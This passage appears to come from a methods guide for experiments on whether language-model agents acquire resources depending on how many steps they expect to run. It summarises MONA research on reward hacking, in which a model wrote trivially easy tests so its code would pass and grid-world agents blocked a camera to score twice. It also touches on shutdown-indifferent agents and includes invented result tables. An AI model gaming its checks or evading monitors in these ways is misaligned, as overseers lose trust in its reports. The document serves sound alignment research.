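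### Checking what the agent understood

The experimenter can save the run just before the agent chooses and question only copies of the agent, so that the questions don't remind the original of its deadline.

The experimenter asks one copy of the agent to recall the step limit in the prompt and another to forecast how many steps it will actually get. If the agent recalls 12 but forecasts 40, it has read the limit but doesn't believe it. If both answers are 12, the manipulation has affected the agent's stated expectations, though not necessarily its planning.

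The third check is a harmless investment with the same arithmetic. In separate runs, the notes don't mention a machine, but the agent can spend five steps sorting the files so that the program then converts three files per step instead of two. Sorting also breaks even at 15 steps, but it gives the agent no new resource. An agent that sorts the files with 20 steps left but not with 12 can evidently weigh a delayed benefit. If the same agent refuses the machine at every horizon, it is reluctant because of something about the machine rather than the delay.

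The main analysis should keep every run, including those whose copies fail a check. Short and long limits may confuse different kinds of agents, so dropping those runs could make the remaining ones no longer comparable. The checks should help to explain the main result.

### Four strengths of manipulation

If acceptance doesn't change with the stated limit, the agents may be insensitive to the horizon, or the sentence in the prompt may have been too weak to affect their choices. Stronger manipulations can help distinguish these explanations, but they also tend to change more than the horizon.

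| Manipulation | What the experimenter does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Gives the limit once in the prompt | The agent may ignore or disbelieve it |
| Displayed throughout | Shows the remaining steps after every step | Constant reminders may change behaviour themselves |
| Experienced | Lets the agent complete several runs of the same length | The agent may copy its earlier actions |
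| Trained or steered | Changes the model's parameters or activations | The change may affect much more than the horizon |

For the experienced version, an agent could complete ten practice runs of 12 steps or three of 40. Both total 120 steps, so the two groups start the test with similar amounts of preceding text. The practice runs should not offer the second machine, because an agent that had already accepted or refused it might repeat that choice. The prompt for the test run gives no limit, so the agent has to infer one from the practice runs.

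Steering changes the model while it runs. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) shifted a 32-billion-parameter model's choices between money now and money later in both directions. A random vector of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects. An acquisition experiment needs the same control. Mráz and Shenk caution that their vector may also represent urgency or abstraction, so steering could reintroduce the confusion between urgency and planning that the design is meant to remove.

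Training offers more control over how far ahead consequences count. The main example is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later in the run, so an agent can learn to prepare a hack several steps ahead. MONA gives each action credit only for its own step, which is equivalent to setting gamma to 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer judges how much the action is likely to help later on and adds that judgement to the reward:

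$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer must base approval on a prediction, not on what happens after the action. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used the results of completed runs as approval, and the hacking came back.

The first demonstration of the effect used Gemini 1.5 Flash on a two-step coding task. The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward at each step. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its program could pass without solving the whole problem. With MONA, the model no longer got credit from the second step for making the tests easy. Its programs earned less of the training reward but did better on hidden tests.

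Another experiment, set in a small grid world, is closer to an investment. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. As with the second machine, it gives up a little early (0.01 points per step) for a larger total later. The more steps of future reward the training took into account, the more likely the agent was to block the camera.

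Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates from the data released for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with the predictions of a trained classifier. The agents still didn't hack, but the best one completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath attributes this to too little training. An acquisition experiment could have the same problem, because an agent that never sets up the machine might have failed to learn the task. The experimenter should check that agents trained on a short horizon can still convert files.

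An agent trained with MONA may still plan more than one step ahead. An overseer who approved of the second machine would teach the agent to acquire it, though the foresight would come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that agents trained this way can still act over long horizons, just as models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. The method removes one incentive to plan ahead but leaves intact whatever planning ability the model already has.

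A variant of MONA that counts actual rewards over a fixed number of future steps would be more useful for the machine experiment. Without approval, a 12-step window should teach the agent to keep converting, while a 20-step window should teach it to set up the five-step machine. Unlike a discount, which would reduce later rewards gradually, a window cuts them off at a known point, so the experimenter can place the cutoff on either side of the break-even horizon.

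In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) varied a discount of this kind in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Before guessing a hidden answer, the agents could pay for tools that gave evidence about it. Training rewarded progress towards the answer, and the discount, a number between 0 and 1, set how much credit an action received for later progress. The agents mostly chose as if they looked one step ahead when the discount was 0 and like a full planner when it was near 1, with the change coming between 0.5 and 0.7.

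When the task was written in ordinary language, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar contrast between training on immediate progress and training on the final result, and the contrast persisted when the experimenters reworded the descriptions. Wu and colleagues chose their test cases in advance so that one-step and full planners would disagree. The design here uses horizons on either side of 15 steps for the same reason. Their tasks were small, with known probabilities and a fixed list of actions, so an experimenter should test whether a trained agent's new horizon carries over to an unfamiliar task, such as running a shop, before interpreting its choices about the machine.

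Training can also change how an agent values the length of its run. Thorstad describes a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents in grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs while doing well in a run of any length. In the shutdown comparison, such an agent should never spend five steps on a request to keep running, but it should still take the second machine when enough steps remain. Nobody appears to have shown this behavior in a language-model agent.

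### How many runs

To compare the acceptance rates of two groups, the number of runs needed in each is approximately

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates the experimenter expects. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Expected rates | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7 |
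| 40% and 25% | about 150 |
| 5% and 2% | about 585 |

A handful of runs would be enough to detect a clean jump at the break-even horizon, though the formula is rough for such small groups. Real agents will probably be less consistent, and 150 runs per group would detect a fall from 40% to 25%. At that size, the 12 main groups would need 1,800 runs and about 36,000 steps. The last row applies to rare behaviour. For example, if the second machine belonged to another team and taking it broke a rule, acceptance might be close to the 5.1% average that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found for their shortcuts.

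Testing whether one effect is larger than another takes more runs than testing a single effect. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether urgent wording lowers acceptance by 15 points more at 40 steps than at 12. That comparison combines the uncertainty of four acceptance rates instead of two, so it needs about 300 runs per group.

It would be better to run 30 versions of the task, with different files and descriptions, five times each in every group than to run one prompt 150 times. Repeating one prompt would measure the response to that prompt very precisely but leave other wordings untested. The analysis should then allow for the similarity between runs of the same version.

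Even a careful plan can underestimate the variation. In a test of whether agents benefit from checking their work, Cole and colleagues expected a standard deviation of 0.08 and found 0.129, so the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 0.026 instead of 0.016. A pilot of 20 or 30 runs per group would give a rough estimate of the rates. The experimenter should also choose one main test before collecting the data, since 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce an average of one false positive if no effects existed. Running all groups over the same period prevents an update to the model or its servers from affecting only some of them.

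### Reading three possible results

The following invented results show the percentage of agents that start setting up the machine.

| Result | Setup time | 8 steps | 12 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jump moves with the setup time | 3 steps | 30 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| | 5 steps | 8 | 15 | 78 | 90 |
| | 10 steps | 3 | 5 | 18 | 77 |
| Acceptance rises equally for every machine | 3 steps | 22 | 37 | 61 | 80 |
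| | 5 steps | 20 | 35 | 60 | 78 |
| | 10 steps | 21 | 34 | 58 | 79 |
| Acceptance stays flat | 3 steps | 52 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| | 5 steps | 48 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| | 10 steps | 49 | 50 | 47 | 51 |

A jump that moves with the setup time would be strong evidence that agents weigh that time against what the machine can still produce. If they also accepted the faster machine at 12 steps, the one-third rule of thumb could not explain their choices. They might still be treating the task as an arithmetic problem, so the experimenter should repeat the experiment with notes that leave out the speeds and let the agents discover them. A jump in the wrong place, such as agents accepting the five-step setup at 40 steps but not at 20, might mean that they plan less than 20 steps ahead or expect the run to end early. The experimenter could use the agents' forecasts to help distinguish these two explanations.

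If acceptance rises equally for every machine, the length of the run affects the agents but the break-even horizon doesn't. An experimenter who tested only the five-step setup would see acceptance rise from 35% at 12 steps to 60% at 20 and could easily take that as support for the theory. The urgency comparison can narrow down the cause. If urgent wording lowers acceptance at 40 steps to near the 12-step level, the agents are probably responding to pressure. If it makes no difference, they may be treating a long run as a sign that the work is important.

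How to interpret a flat result depends on the checks. If agents forecast the same number of steps whatever limit the prompt gives, the prompt hasn't changed how long they expect to run, and the experimenter should try a countdown or practice runs. If their forecasts are right and they sort the files at 20 steps but not at 12, they can weigh a delayed benefit but don't do so for the machine. If their forecasts are right and they sort equally often at every horizon, they probably don't plan that far ahead in this kind of task, and the experiment can't show how an agent that did plan that far ahead would treat the machine.
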